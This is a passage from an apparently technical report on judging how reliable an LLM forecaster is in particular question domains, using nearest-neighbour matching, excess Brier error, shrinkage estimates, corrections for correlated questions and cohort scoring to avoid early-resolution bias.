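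The tree can misclassify a question at any fork, and an error near the top sends the question to an unrelated set of past questions. The tree also assigns every question to the nearest branch, even if the question fits none of them. Because the algorithm groups descriptions by meaning, a branch of similar questions can still contain both easy and hard ones.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour method has no fixed domains. The system turns the new question into a vector, finds the k past questions with the closest vectors, and averages the results on those. In the version that *LLM Router* (2026) describes, closer neighbours count for more. Applied to forecasts, the estimate is

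estimated excess error = Σ (eᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ),

where eᵢ is the excess error on past question i and dᵢ its distance from the new question. For example, three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with excess errors of +0.10, −0.04 and +0.20, give an estimate of +0.074. The closest neighbour has more than half the weight, so the three carry only about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted questions.

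The method is easy to maintain because a developer can add new queries to the collection without retraining anything, as *Federate the Router* (2026) notes. This suits a track record that grows whenever a question resolves. More complex methods seem to add little. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared nearest neighbours with 11 trained predictors of which model would answer a query correctly. Across five benchmarks, the trained predictors improved the ranking of models by at most 0.006 and had no clear advantage on hard queries. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) also argued that simple neighbours can beat complex predictors. These comparisons show only that the alternatives are not much better, so neighbours may still predict errors poorly.

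The main weakness is that similarly worded questions can differ in difficulty. ForecastBench includes questions about whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1% and about players' positions in the world rankings. Both kinds are about chess ratings on Wikipedia, but by Murphy's count, 1% of the first kind and 68% of the second resolve Yes. Always forecasting those frequencies would give a Brier score of about 0.01 on the first kind and 0.22 on the second. Even questions that differ by a single number can differ in difficulty. When the S&P 500 is near 6,000, it is hard to say whether it will close above 6,050 on Friday but easy to say whether it will close above 3,000.

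*VDAR-Router* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A language model writes an analysis of what makes the query difficult, and the system searches for past queries with similar analyses, so the quality of the analysis limits the quality of the match. For the S&P question, the analysis could mention how far the index is from the threshold and how much it usually moves in a week.

Neighbours may also be near-copies of one another. ForecastBench repeats the same question on different dates and scores it at several later dates. Murphy's 400 questions included only 355 distinct ones but produced 791 scored outcomes. If a share price collapses and stays low, the system may find several neighbours that all reflect the same collapse, and it should count them as one event.

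### Why topic is not enough

Le's study of market prices shows how much a topic label can leave out. It covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and measures calibration with a slope. A slope of 1 means prices are well calibrated, if they do not lean towards Yes or No overall. Above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and below 1 they are too extreme. The figures below are for Kalshi.

| Topic | Under 1 hour left | 24–48 hours | Over 1 month |
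|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Weather prices are too extreme in the last hour and too cautious more than a month ahead, so a single record for weather would average two opposite errors. Le divided the Kalshi trades into 216 cells by topic, time left and trade size, and calculated how much of the variation in slope each factor explained. Time left accounted for 30%, topic for 15%, and the specific combination of the two for another 26%. The first two shares depend partly on the order in which the analysis adds the factors, and about half of the raw variation is probably noise. The results agree with an earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that timing mattered more than topic. However, they describe the errors of markets, and a language model's errors could follow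 a different pattern.

Questions can also be usefully divided by whether they have a market price. In Murphy's tests, the system's excess error was about −0.035 relative to past frequencies and −0.008 relative to market prices, and only the first improvement was statistically significant. Data source also predicted accuracy well on ForecastBench, but a user's own question does not come with a source. Murphy suggests estimating a class label for such questions but has not yet tested this.

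Some signs that a question is hard appear only while the system is working on it. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true number 90% of the time. The ranges contained it about 86% of the time when a model searched once, but 65% of the time after five rounds of searching. Models search longer when a question is hard, and that difficulty, rather than the extra searching, probably caused the errors. The system can therefore use the number of rounds as a sign of difficulty before it answers. Most models' ranges were also less reliable for large answers, containing more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The system doesn't know the answer in advance, so it would have to use its own estimate of the size.

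A model's written reasoning can also help separate good answers from bad ones within a topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers to computer-security questions that a reliability predictor had rated 70–80% likely to be right. The predictor's average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The group is small, and the questions were about known facts. Still, on three of four larger test sets, grouping answers by features of the reasoning gave better Brier scores than grouping by topic.

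The weak results on conditional questions suggest that a question's form also matters. Region is a plausible addition, because news searches find much less about some countries than others, but the breakdowns discussed so far do not test it.

### One question in several domains

The Kenyan question belongs to at least five domains at once:

| Feature | Domain |
|---|---|
| Topic | Economics |
| Region | Africa |
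| Time to resolution | 6 to 12 months |
| Form | Yes or no, with no condition |
| Reference forecast | No market price |

A system can place a question in several domains at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) corrects confidence scores across overlapping groups, and requires only that the system can tell which groups a new item belongs to. It suggests forming the groups by clustering vectors or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each item. A forecaster could use questions such as "Does the outcome depend on one official body's decision?" Such groups are easier to understand than clusters, and a developer can add new ones at any time.

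Requiring past questions to match a new one on every feature would usually leave too few to assess the forecaster's track record. Suppose that, of 1,000 resolved questions, 15% are about economics, 10% are about Africa, 20% had 6 to 12 months to run and 30% had no market price. If these features are independent, about one question has all four (0.15 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 0.9). The system therefore has to combine evidence from broader domains, for example through shrinkage, which moves a small domain's score towards the overall average.

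### The cost of cutting finely

Narrow domains also create weak spots that do not exist. Take a forecaster that is exactly as good as its reference on every kind of question, and divide its 1,000 resolved questions into 40 domains of 25. If excess error on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

0.2 / √25 = 0.04.

Some domains will score badly by chance. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst domain will show an excess error of about 2.16 × 0.04 ≈ 0.09. A user would see a serious weakness where there is none. The best domain will look misleadingly strong, at about −0.09. The results for other divisions of the same 1,000 questions are as follows.

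| Domains | Questions in each | Standard error | Worst domain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.014 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.020 | +0.03 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.040 | +0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.063 | +0.16 |

Claude Opus 4.5's excess error on the 19 "mentions" questions from Kalshi was +0.124. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that is 2.7 standard errors above zero. The worst of ten such categories would reach that level by chance only about 3% of the time, so the weakness is probably real. The model's excess error of +0.042 on 11 crypto questions is well within the range of chance.

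### Finding weak groups without being fooled

A program that searches thousands of possible groups for the worst one is especially likely to find groups that look weak only by chance. EvalTree reduces this risk by ignoring branches with too few items and testing whether a branch's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch as weak only if every sufficiently large branch directly below it is also weak. If a model does poorly at algebra overall but well at basic operations, EvalTree searches the branches within algebra for a more specific weakness.

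These rules do not correct for the number of tests. With 40 domains and the usual 5% error rate, a forecaster with no weaknesses would still fail about two tests. Zeng and colleagues leave users to compensate through their choice of threshold. A strict correction for 40 tests would prevent false warnings, but it would require an excess error of about 0.12 in a domain of 25 questions. A domain that really was 0.10 worse than the reference would reach that only about 30% of the time.

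Shuffling the data measures how strong a pattern chance alone can produce. Le randomly reassigned the slopes among the 216 cells and refitted the full model, repeating this 5,000 times. The model explained 87% of the variation in the real data. In the shuffled data, which had no real pattern, it explained 33% on average and never more than 53%. A forecasting system could shuffle the domain labels on its questions in the same way and compare its worst real domain with the worst domain in each shuffle.

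The best safeguard is to test a suspected weakness on questions that were not used to find it. In the 40-domain example, the worst domain's expected excess error on 25 fresh questions is zero, so a false weakness will usually disappear. Zeng and colleagues checked their branches on held-out items, and accuracy in the weak ones generally stayed below the threshold. They also planted ten known weaknesses in artificial results and compared methods at different numbers of reported weaknesses. At most of those numbers, their method recovered the planted weaknesses more accurately than two alternatives.

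Instead of waiting for fresh questions to resolve, forecasters can search for weak groups in the older part of the record and check them in the newer part. But with 1,000 questions, this leaves only 12 or 13 per domain in each half, which raises the chance error in the worst domain from 0.09 to about 0.12. It is safer to start with a few broad domains chosen before anyone looks at the scores.

To suit forecasts, EvalTree's test also needs to compare average errors instead of counting right and wrong answers. Suppose a forecaster's error is 0.01 lower than the market's on 20 questions and 0.30 higher on five. The forecaster beats the market on 80% of the questions, but its average error is 0.052 higher than the market's.

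Even when a forecaster's low score in a domain is confirmed, the cause may be a fault in the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low in a category about ethical and sensitive communication. Many requests in that category were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Someone should read a sample of the questions in a weak domain before the system warns users about it.

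### Questions unlike anything in the record

Every method described here returns a match, however poor, so the system needs a separate check for unfamiliar questions. A large distance to the nearest neighbours is one sign that a question is unfamiliar, but a fixed limit on distance is unreliable. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, studied when a system should reject an image caption as probably wrong. They found that similarity scores for equally good matches varied across the vector space. If question vectors behave the same way, a fixed limit would reject ordinary questions on some topics and accept unfamiliar ones on others.

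A relative distance is safer. Suppose a new question is 0.30 from its nearest neighbours. If those neighbours are typically 0.10 from their own nearest neighbours, the new question is three times as isolated as they are and probably unfamiliar. If that typical distance is 0.28, the new question's distance is normal for that part of the record.

Low classifier confidence is another sign that a question fits no domain well. To measure confidence, the system can get a probability for each topic, or classify several rewordings of the question and see whether the label changes. But confidence may also be low for a question about a medical regulation because it belongs to both medicine and law. High confidence can mislead too, since the first question about a new kind of technology may be labeled "technology" with near certainty although no past question resembles it. Checking both confidence and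 similarity to past questions catches more poorly fitting questions than either check does alone.

The system should treat an unfamiliar question as having a thin record, even if the closest domain has a long one. When Le left out a whole topic and predicted its calibration from the other topics, the predictions were poor. If the record contains nothing about central banks, a good score on company earnings is weak evidence that the forecaster will do well on a question about Kenya's central bank.

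## Estimating reliability from few resolved questions

Once the system has placed a question in a domain, it needs a reliability estimate, which consists of the forecaster's likely excess error there and the uncertainty in that figure. The obvious estimate, an average of past scores in the domain, mostly reflects chance when few questions have resolved.

### Miscalibration that is only chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 25 forecasts, five each at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected calibration error, a common summary of miscalibration, is the average gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, weighted by group size. With five events in the 0.1 group, the closest possible shares to 10% are 0% and 20%, so the gap is at least 0.1. The expected gaps are as follows:

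| Stated probability | Expected gap with five forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.118 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 |
| Average of the five groups | 0.154 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster shows an average error of about 0.15. This falls to about 0.06 with 25 forecasts at each level and to 0.03 with 100.

Karkar and Chopra published calibration errors for four models in six categories of 25 questions each. When the models had no news, the 24 errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.49. Seven were 0.20 or lower, which is little evidence of miscalibration, because roughly one in seven perfectly calibrated forecasters like the one above would score worse than 0.20. The four highest, from 0.42 to 0.49, are too large to be due to chance, but they all belong to GPT-4.1, whose confidence figures probably had the recording fault described earlier.

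The chance error also depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts. Smaller groups have noisier averages, which push the measured error up, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Putting all 25 forecasts in one group would lower the chance error to about 0.07, but forecasts of 0.9 that are too high could then cancel out forecasts of 0.1 that are too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of groups grows with the sample size, and that the measured error can be too low as well as too high.

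Excess error is a better basis for a warning because chance does not systematically push it upward, though it can still be much too high or much too low.

### How noisy excess error is

On one question, let p be the forecast, b the reference forecast and o the outcome (1 or 0). The excess error is

(p − o)² − (b − o)² = p² − b² − 2(p − b)o.

It can take only two values, which are 2|p − b| apart. If the forecaster says 0.7 and the market says 0.5, the excess error is −0.16 if the event happens and +0.24 if it does not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the standard deviation for an event whose true chance is q:

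standard deviation = 2|p − b| √(q(1 − q))

For the forecast of 0.7 and an event with an even chance, this is 0.2. A forecaster who copies the market has no noise and no excess error. Larger disagreements with the reference reveal more about skill but make the scores noisier.

The examples below use a standard deviation per question, s, of 0.2. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports standard errors that imply a similar spread for ordinary Brier scores, between 0.18 and 0.26 for 12 models on 334 questions. Subtracting a reference forecast's score usually removes some noise, because the forecaster and the reference tend to score badly on the same questions. A cautious system could therefore have a much smaller s, so a developer should measure it on the system's own record.

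Noise of this size makes small weaknesses hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 from the market requires about 350 independent questions, and a difference of 0.03 requires 155. They assume that forecasts typically differ from the market price by 0.15, which gives an s of 0.15. With an s of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.02 would require about 620 questions.

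Few domains have that many questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses 11,355 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, of which 6,163 are about politics and 58 about education. With an s of 0.2, the standard error of excess error would be 0.003 in politics and 0.026 in education. One of Lu's categories has 16 questions, so its standard error would be 0.05, which is larger than most differences a warning system is meant to detect.

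The standard error itself can be wrong in a small domain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations of right-or-wrong answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model answers every question correctly, the usual interval has no width, as though its accuracy were known exactly. Forecasts of rare events can cause a similar problem. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of them happens, and the scores will then look far more consistent than they are.

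It is safer to estimate s from all domains together, or to calculate the noise from the forecasts themselves. The formula above needs only p, b and q, and the reference forecast can serve as an estimate of q. A forecast of 0.10 against a market price of 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.02, a tenth of the value assumed here, so a domain full of such questions needs far fewer outcomes.

### Shrinkage

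A forecaster's scores in other domains are also evidence of how reliable it is in a given domain. If it roughly matches its reference in most domains, an excess error of +0.08 on ten questions is more likely to be bad luck than the same excess on 400. Shrinkage accounts for this by pulling each domain's observed score toward the average of all domains.

The method assumes that true excess errors vary between domains with a standard deviation t around an overall mean. A domain's observed score varies around its true value with variance s²/n, where n is the number of resolved questions. To combine the observed score with the overall mean, weight each by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the domain's own score is then

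w = (n/s²) / (n/s² + 1/t²) = t² / (t² + s²/n),

and the reliability estimate has two parts:

estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × overall mean

standard deviation = t √(1 − w)

With s = 0.2 and t = 0.03, the weight on a domain's own score simplifies to n / (n + 44), so a domain needs 44 resolved questions before its score counts as much as the overall mean.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested this kind of shrinkage on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). They drew small samples from large sets of test questions, estimated accuracy by topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full sets, repeating the process 1,000 times. They pulled each topic's estimate toward a prediction based on results for other topics, rather than toward a single mean. On multiple-choice tests, the average squared error was 30% lower than for raw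 averages. When every topic had the same number of questions, the typical reduction was 19% with 10 questions, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. On one set of text-generation tasks with large topics, however, raw averages were slightly more accurate. The tests used questions with known answers, so the size of the gain for forecasts is uncertain.

### A forecaster with six domains

Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 resolved questions in five domains and none in a sixth. The overall mean is 0, and s and t are as above. The last column gives the chance that the true excess error is above 0.02, an arbitrary threshold for a weakness worth mentioning.

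| Domain | Questions | Observed excess error | Weight | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 400 | −0.02 | 0.90 | −0.018 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Economics | 300 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Sports | 240 | +0.01 | 0.84 | +0.008 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| Health | 50 | +0.03 | 0.53 | +0.016 | 0.021 | 0.42 |
| Space | 10 | +0.08 | 0.18 | +0.015 | 0.027 | 0.42 |
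| New domain | 0 | none | 0 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.25 |

Space has by far the worst observed score, but its estimate is slightly better than health's. A score based on ten questions has a standard error of 0.063, so a domain with no weakness would score +0.08 or worse about 10% of the time.

The forecaster is as likely to be weak in health as in space (42%), although health has five times as many questions. The two domains still differ in ways that affect what to do next. The chance of a severe weakness, an excess error above 0.06, is about 2% in health and 5% in space, and the chance that the forecaster beats its reference is 22% in health and 29% in space. New outcomes will also change the estimate for space faster. The system therefore has to keep both the estimate and its standard deviation, because the probability of weakness alone would not distinguish the two domains.

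The new domain has a 25% chance of being weak. This is higher than the chance for sports, even though the forecaster has done slightly worse than its reference in sports. The 25% reflects only how much domains differ from one another, not evidence against the forecaster. The chance at which the system should warn users depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed weakness.

A significance test would miss most of this. The result for health is 1.1 standard errors above zero and the result for space is 1.3, so neither is significant at the usual level. A system that warned only about significant weaknesses would not warn users about either.

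Fogliato and colleagues note that shrinkage can also make the estimate for a particular group worse, because it aims to reduce the average error across all groups. Their 95% intervals are designed to contain the true value in 95% of groups on average, so they may do so less often in an unusual group. This matters because warnings are most important in unusual domains. If the forecaster's true excess error on space really is +0.08, the estimate of +0.015 is much too low. However, the estimate would rise fairly quickly if the observed score stayed at +0.08, passing +0.02 after 15 questions and reaching +0.042 after 50.

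The calculation also assumes that a forecaster's skill is normally distributed across domains, which makes extreme weaknesses very rare. But a forecaster may be ordinary in most domains and terrible in one, as language models were on seasonal temperatures. A distribution that makes extreme values more likely would pull a very bad score less strongly toward the mean.

### Estimating how much domains differ

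The value of t strongly affects the results. With the same observed scores, other values give these chances of an excess error above 0.02:

| Spread between domains (t) | Health | Space | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Observed scores vary more than true ones because they include chance error. A simple estimate of t therefore subtracts the expected chance error from the observed variation:

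t² = average over domains of [(observed score − overall mean)² − s²/n]

If the result is negative, the developer sets it to zero. Fogliato and colleagues use the same formula but replace the overall mean with their predictions.

The estimate of t is very unstable when there are few domains. The formula gives 0.023 for the five domains with a record but 0.007 when space is left out, so the ten questions about space account for most of the apparent difference between domains. The value of 0.03 used in the example could not have come reliably from this record. A developer with five domains needs outside evidence about t, for example from earlier versions of the system or from other forecasters scored on the same kinds of question.

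An estimate of zero variation between domains is especially misleading. It gives each domain's own record a weight of zero, so every domain receives the overall mean with no uncertainty, and the system would never warn about one domain in particular. Chance can produce this estimate even when domains differ. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on automated marking, refitted its model with Bayesian methods to address the same risk of overconfidence.

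A hierarchical Bayesian model treats t as unknown too. It starts with a range of plausible values, gives more weight to those that fit the observed scores, and averages the results. If the three values in the table were equally plausible after this step, the chance of a weakness would be 0.38 for health, 0.41 for space and 0.24 for the new domain. The starting range matters a great deal with only five domains, so the developer should check how far the warnings change under other reasonable ranges. It hardly matters with many domains, because the data then largely determine t.

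Another option is to choose the value of t that gives the best predictions on questions left out of the calculation. Murphy used this approach for a related purpose, deciding how far to pull a forecast toward the market price or past frequency when several runs of the system disagreed. On ForecastBench, the best setting was no shrinkage. A developer can test directly whether pulling toward an average improves predictions.

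The overall mean depends on how the domains are weighted. The forecaster's excess error averages −0.003 over all 1,000 questions, mostly because of politics. The plain average of the five domains is +0.020, mostly because of space. The usual compromise weights each domain by its w and gives +0.006, close to the 0 assumed in the example.

### Questions that belong to several domains

The question about Kenya's central bank belongs to several domains, each with its own record. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they ask whether a treatment works equally well for patients of different ages, sexes and regions. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares one-way models, which shrink the estimates for groups defined by one characteristic at a time, with global models, which include all characteristics together.

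For the Kenyan question, one-way models would give a separate estimate for each feature and no rule for choosing between them. A global model gives one. Suppose that, after shrinkage, the model adds 0.00 for economics, +0.01 for Africa, +0.01 for the time span and −0.005 for the lack of a market price to an overall mean of 0. The estimate is +0.015. If the standard deviations of the four effects are 0.011, 0.020, 0.015 and 0.010 and their errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

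√(0.011² + 0.020² + 0.015² + 0.010²) = 0.029,

and the chance of an excess error above 0.02 is 43%. The system can make this estimate even if no past question had all four features.

Adding separate effects misses weaknesses that appear only in combination. Le's study of market prices found large interactions between topic and time left. The model can include an extra term for each combination, but most combinations will have few questions, so it has to shrink those terms strongly toward zero.

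### Why an unfamiliar domain may be worse than average

Shrinkage assumes that a new domain is a random draw from the same population as the familiar ones, which may not be true. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that forecasting platforms favour topics that interest their users. Markets have too many questions about American politics, economics and sport, and backtests favour questions that resolve quickly. Developers also improve their systems using the questions they have. A domain with no record is therefore more likely to involve places with little news coverage, slow events or unusual sources, where the system may search badly.

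If unfamiliar domains have an average excess error of +0.02 instead of 0, the chance that the new domain is weak rises from 25% to 50%. The chance for space rises from 42% to 66%, because its estimate depends mostly on that average. The chance for politics hardly changes. Setting the average too low therefore understates the chance of weakness most in the domains where users most need a warning.

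The bias could also run the other way. An obscure topic may have no market price to compare against, only a rough past frequency, which was easier for Murphy's system to beat. Forecasts in unfamiliar domains may well have high Brier scores, but it is unclear for any given system whether their excess errors are also high.

A developer can check whether domains with few questions do worse by comparing their average excess error with that of domains with many. If they do, the mean for a new domain should come from the small domains. A more flexible method predicts each domain's mean from features such as the time span or the number of news articles found, but this may add little. In tests by Fogliato and colleagues, the predictions depended heavily on which model was answering and only slightly on descriptions of the topic. If the data are inconclusive, the developer can use a larger t for unfamiliar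 domains. Raising t from 0.03 to 0.05 increases the estimated chance that the new domain is weak from 25% to 34%.

### Many questions about one event

All the calculations so far assume that questions are independent, but the AI milestones discussed earlier were not. Elections cause the same problem. Suppose 20 questions depend on who wins, such as which bills will pass and who will run the central bank. A forecaster who favours the losing candidate more strongly than the market does may lose to the market on most of them. Paleka and colleagues describe how a contestant could exploit this by answering every question as if one candidate were certain to win, which would lead to either an excellent score or a terrible one.

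Dependence between questions is a problem when the forecaster disagrees with the reference in the same direction on many related questions, because the outcome affects excess error only in proportion to p − b, the gap between forecast and reference. If the forecaster agreed with the market on all 20 questions, an upset would increase both errors equally and leave excess error unchanged.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. If each event has m questions and their excess errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, then

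effective number = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

For 20 questions on one election with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 3. Adding more questions about the same election cannot raise it above 1/0.3, or 3.3. Suppose the 400 politics questions in the example concern 20 events, with 20 questions on each.

| Correlation within an event | Effective number | Weight | Chance above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
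| 0 | 400 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 138 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a record of 400 questions provides little more information than the 50 independent questions in health. The forecaster still appears to be good at politics, but that conclusion is much less certain.

The effect can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error three times as large, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Miller's method does not need a separate estimate of ρ:

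1. Group the questions by the event that decides them.
2. Subtract the domain's average excess error from the excess error on each question.
3. Add up the differences within each event and square each total.
4. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

For example, a forecaster might have eight resolved questions with an average excess error of 0. Four depend on one election and each have an excess error of +0.10, while the other four are unrelated and each have −0.10. Treating all eight as independent gives a standard error of 0.035, while grouping the election questions gives 0.056.

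This method also needs a fair number of events. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that, with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the grouped intervals were too narrow in small samples, and that a Bayesian model with a separate level for groups did better. For a forecaster, such a model would estimate an effect for each domain, an effect for each event within it, and the remaining noise on each question.

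Published comparisons often treat related forecasts as independent. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says its tests do this and may overstate confidence if accuracy is correlated within topics. The paper cites the variety of topics as some reassurance, which is reasonable for an overall score but not for a single domain, where variety is smallest. In the version of the benchmark that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 3,353 questions on security and defence came from one database of armed conflict and followed a few templates. Murphy's comparisons with other systems also treated forecasts of the same question for different dates as separate events, although other tests in the same study kept those dates together.

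Ignoring dependence also distorts the estimate of t. An unlucky election can make politics look unlike other domains, and the formula will count the difference as a difference in skill unless n in s²/n is the effective number of questions. Some events, such as a pandemic, would change outcomes in health, economics and sport together, so bad scores in all three would be weaker evidence of a general decline than they seem.

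### Giving older forecasts less weight

A record may also include forecasts from models that the system no longer uses. Old results reduce noise but may describe a different forecaster.

One solution is to let each result lose half its weight after a fixed period, the half-life:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

The domain's score becomes a weighted average, and its effective number of questions is

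(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If the 240 sports questions resolved evenly over two years, the effective number of questions is about 153 with a half-life of six months and 86 with a half-life of three months. The weight on the domain's own score falls from 0.84 with no discounting to 0.77 and 0.66, respectively. A shorter half-life reduces the effective number of questions in every domain and pulls all domains closer to the mean. The developer can choose the half-life by testing which value would have best predicted excess errors in later months. The developer should measure age from the date of the forecast, because a question that resolved yesterday may have been forecast by a model retired a year ago.

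Gradual decay fits poorly when the developer replaces the model all at once. The old estimate can then be the starting point for the new model, with extra uncertainty for the change. Politics had an estimate of −0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.009. If model changes typically shift a domain's excess error by 0.02, the new standard deviation is √(0.009² + 0.02²) = 0.022, and the chance of a weakness rises from almost zero to about 4%. New outcomes then update this estimate as usual.

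The developer could also cap the number of questions that the old record counts for. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) does this in an extreme form when predicting whether an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark. It gives earlier public results the weight of only two observations, so a few new outcomes soon outweigh them. A cap of two would be too low for estimating excess error, because even ten questions provide little information about it. The cap would discard nearly everything learned from 400 politics questions, and the new version's estimate would depend mostly on its first few outcomes.

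## Evidence to use when outcomes are late or missing

All the estimates so far rely on resolved questions, and in many domains few questions resolve soon enough to help. Each ForecastBench question about an economic or weather series asks for forecasts for eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead. When Murphy collected outcomes in April 2026 for two batches of questions from the previous autumn, a typical question of this type had outcomes for three of its eight dates, and about 100 of the 250 market questions in each batch had resolved. The ten-year outcomes will arrive in 2035, long after developers have replaced the models that made the forecasts.

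Outcomes for rare events may arrive on time but reveal little about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If that is correct, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is 2%, there is still a 13% chance that none does. Other topics, such as Kenyan interest rates, may have no record because nobody has asked about them.

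Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of a person's intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person could learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice and rapid, clear feedback, according to the online chapter *19 Expertise*. Stock picking offers few regularities to learn, because prices should already reflect public information. Poker is also uncertain, but players can learn its regularities from the cards.

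A forecaster of share prices fails the first condition, so more feedback would help little, and a forecaster of events in 2040 fails the second. The comparison with people is loose, because a language model learns mainly from text rather than from the results of its own forecasts. But a developer who wants to estimate the model's reliability also needs its errors to follow a pattern, and needs enough outcomes soon after the forecasts to find that pattern.

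### Why the first outcomes mislead

A developer who is short of outcomes may be tempted to score whatever has resolved so far. Suppose the system correctly gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events happening within a year. By midyear about ten have happened, and those ten questions have resolved Yes. The other 90 are still open, because the events could still happen. On the ten resolved questions the system's Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. By the end of the year 20 questions have resolved Yes and 80 No, and the average is

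0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

Comparing the system with a reference forecast does not remove this bias. A reference that gives every event a 40% chance scores 0.36 on the ten early outcomes, so the system appears to have an excess error of +0.28. Over the full year, the reference scores 0.20 and the system's excess error is −0.04. A warning based on the midyear figures would steer users toward the worse forecast. The bias is reversed for questions about whether something will last, such as whether a minister will stay in office all year, because these questions can resolve early only as No.

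Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. The forecasts still looked too low until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved events from Metaculus. Of these, 35 had deadlines later than the day of the analysis, such as the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including them raised the frequency of Yes outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. They were only 1.7% of the sample, but the share could be far larger in a new domain, where most deadlines have yet to pass.

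The remedy is to score questions in cohorts. A cohort is all the questions that the system answered in one period and that share a deadline. The developer waits for the deadline, allows some time for late resolutions, and then scores the whole cohort at once, including questions that resolved Yes early. If deadlines differ, the developer can leave out every question whose deadline is still ahead, even if it has already resolved.

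If the system defines domains by time, it should group questions by their stated deadlines. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against grouping them by how long they took to resolve, because the quick group will contain many events that came surprisingly early. The Kenyan question therefore belongs with those that had about seven months to run, even if the central bank cuts rates in January.

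Developers can score a system sooner if they ask it for probabilities at several dates. If the system also gives each of the 100 events a 10% chance of happening by midyear, the developer can score all 100 forecasts in July. If ten of the events have happened by then, the score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which is what correct forecasts of 10% should average. Lehmann recommends this approach for cases such as the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California. Those forecasts gave probabilities for a 30-year period, so nobody can score them fairly before 2038, whereas yearly probabilities would have allowed a fair score every year.

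### Backtests

A backtest on past questions can supply hundreds of outcomes at once, even in a domain with no live record. The main danger is leakage, in which later information reaches the forecaster through search results, training data or the choice of questions. Murphy used four layers of defence against it:

1. The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
2. A language model reads each result and removes those that contain later information, because a page can keep its old date after an update.
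3. The data tools return no values from after the forecast date.
4. The system blocks web addresses that might show the answer, such as the page of the market itself.

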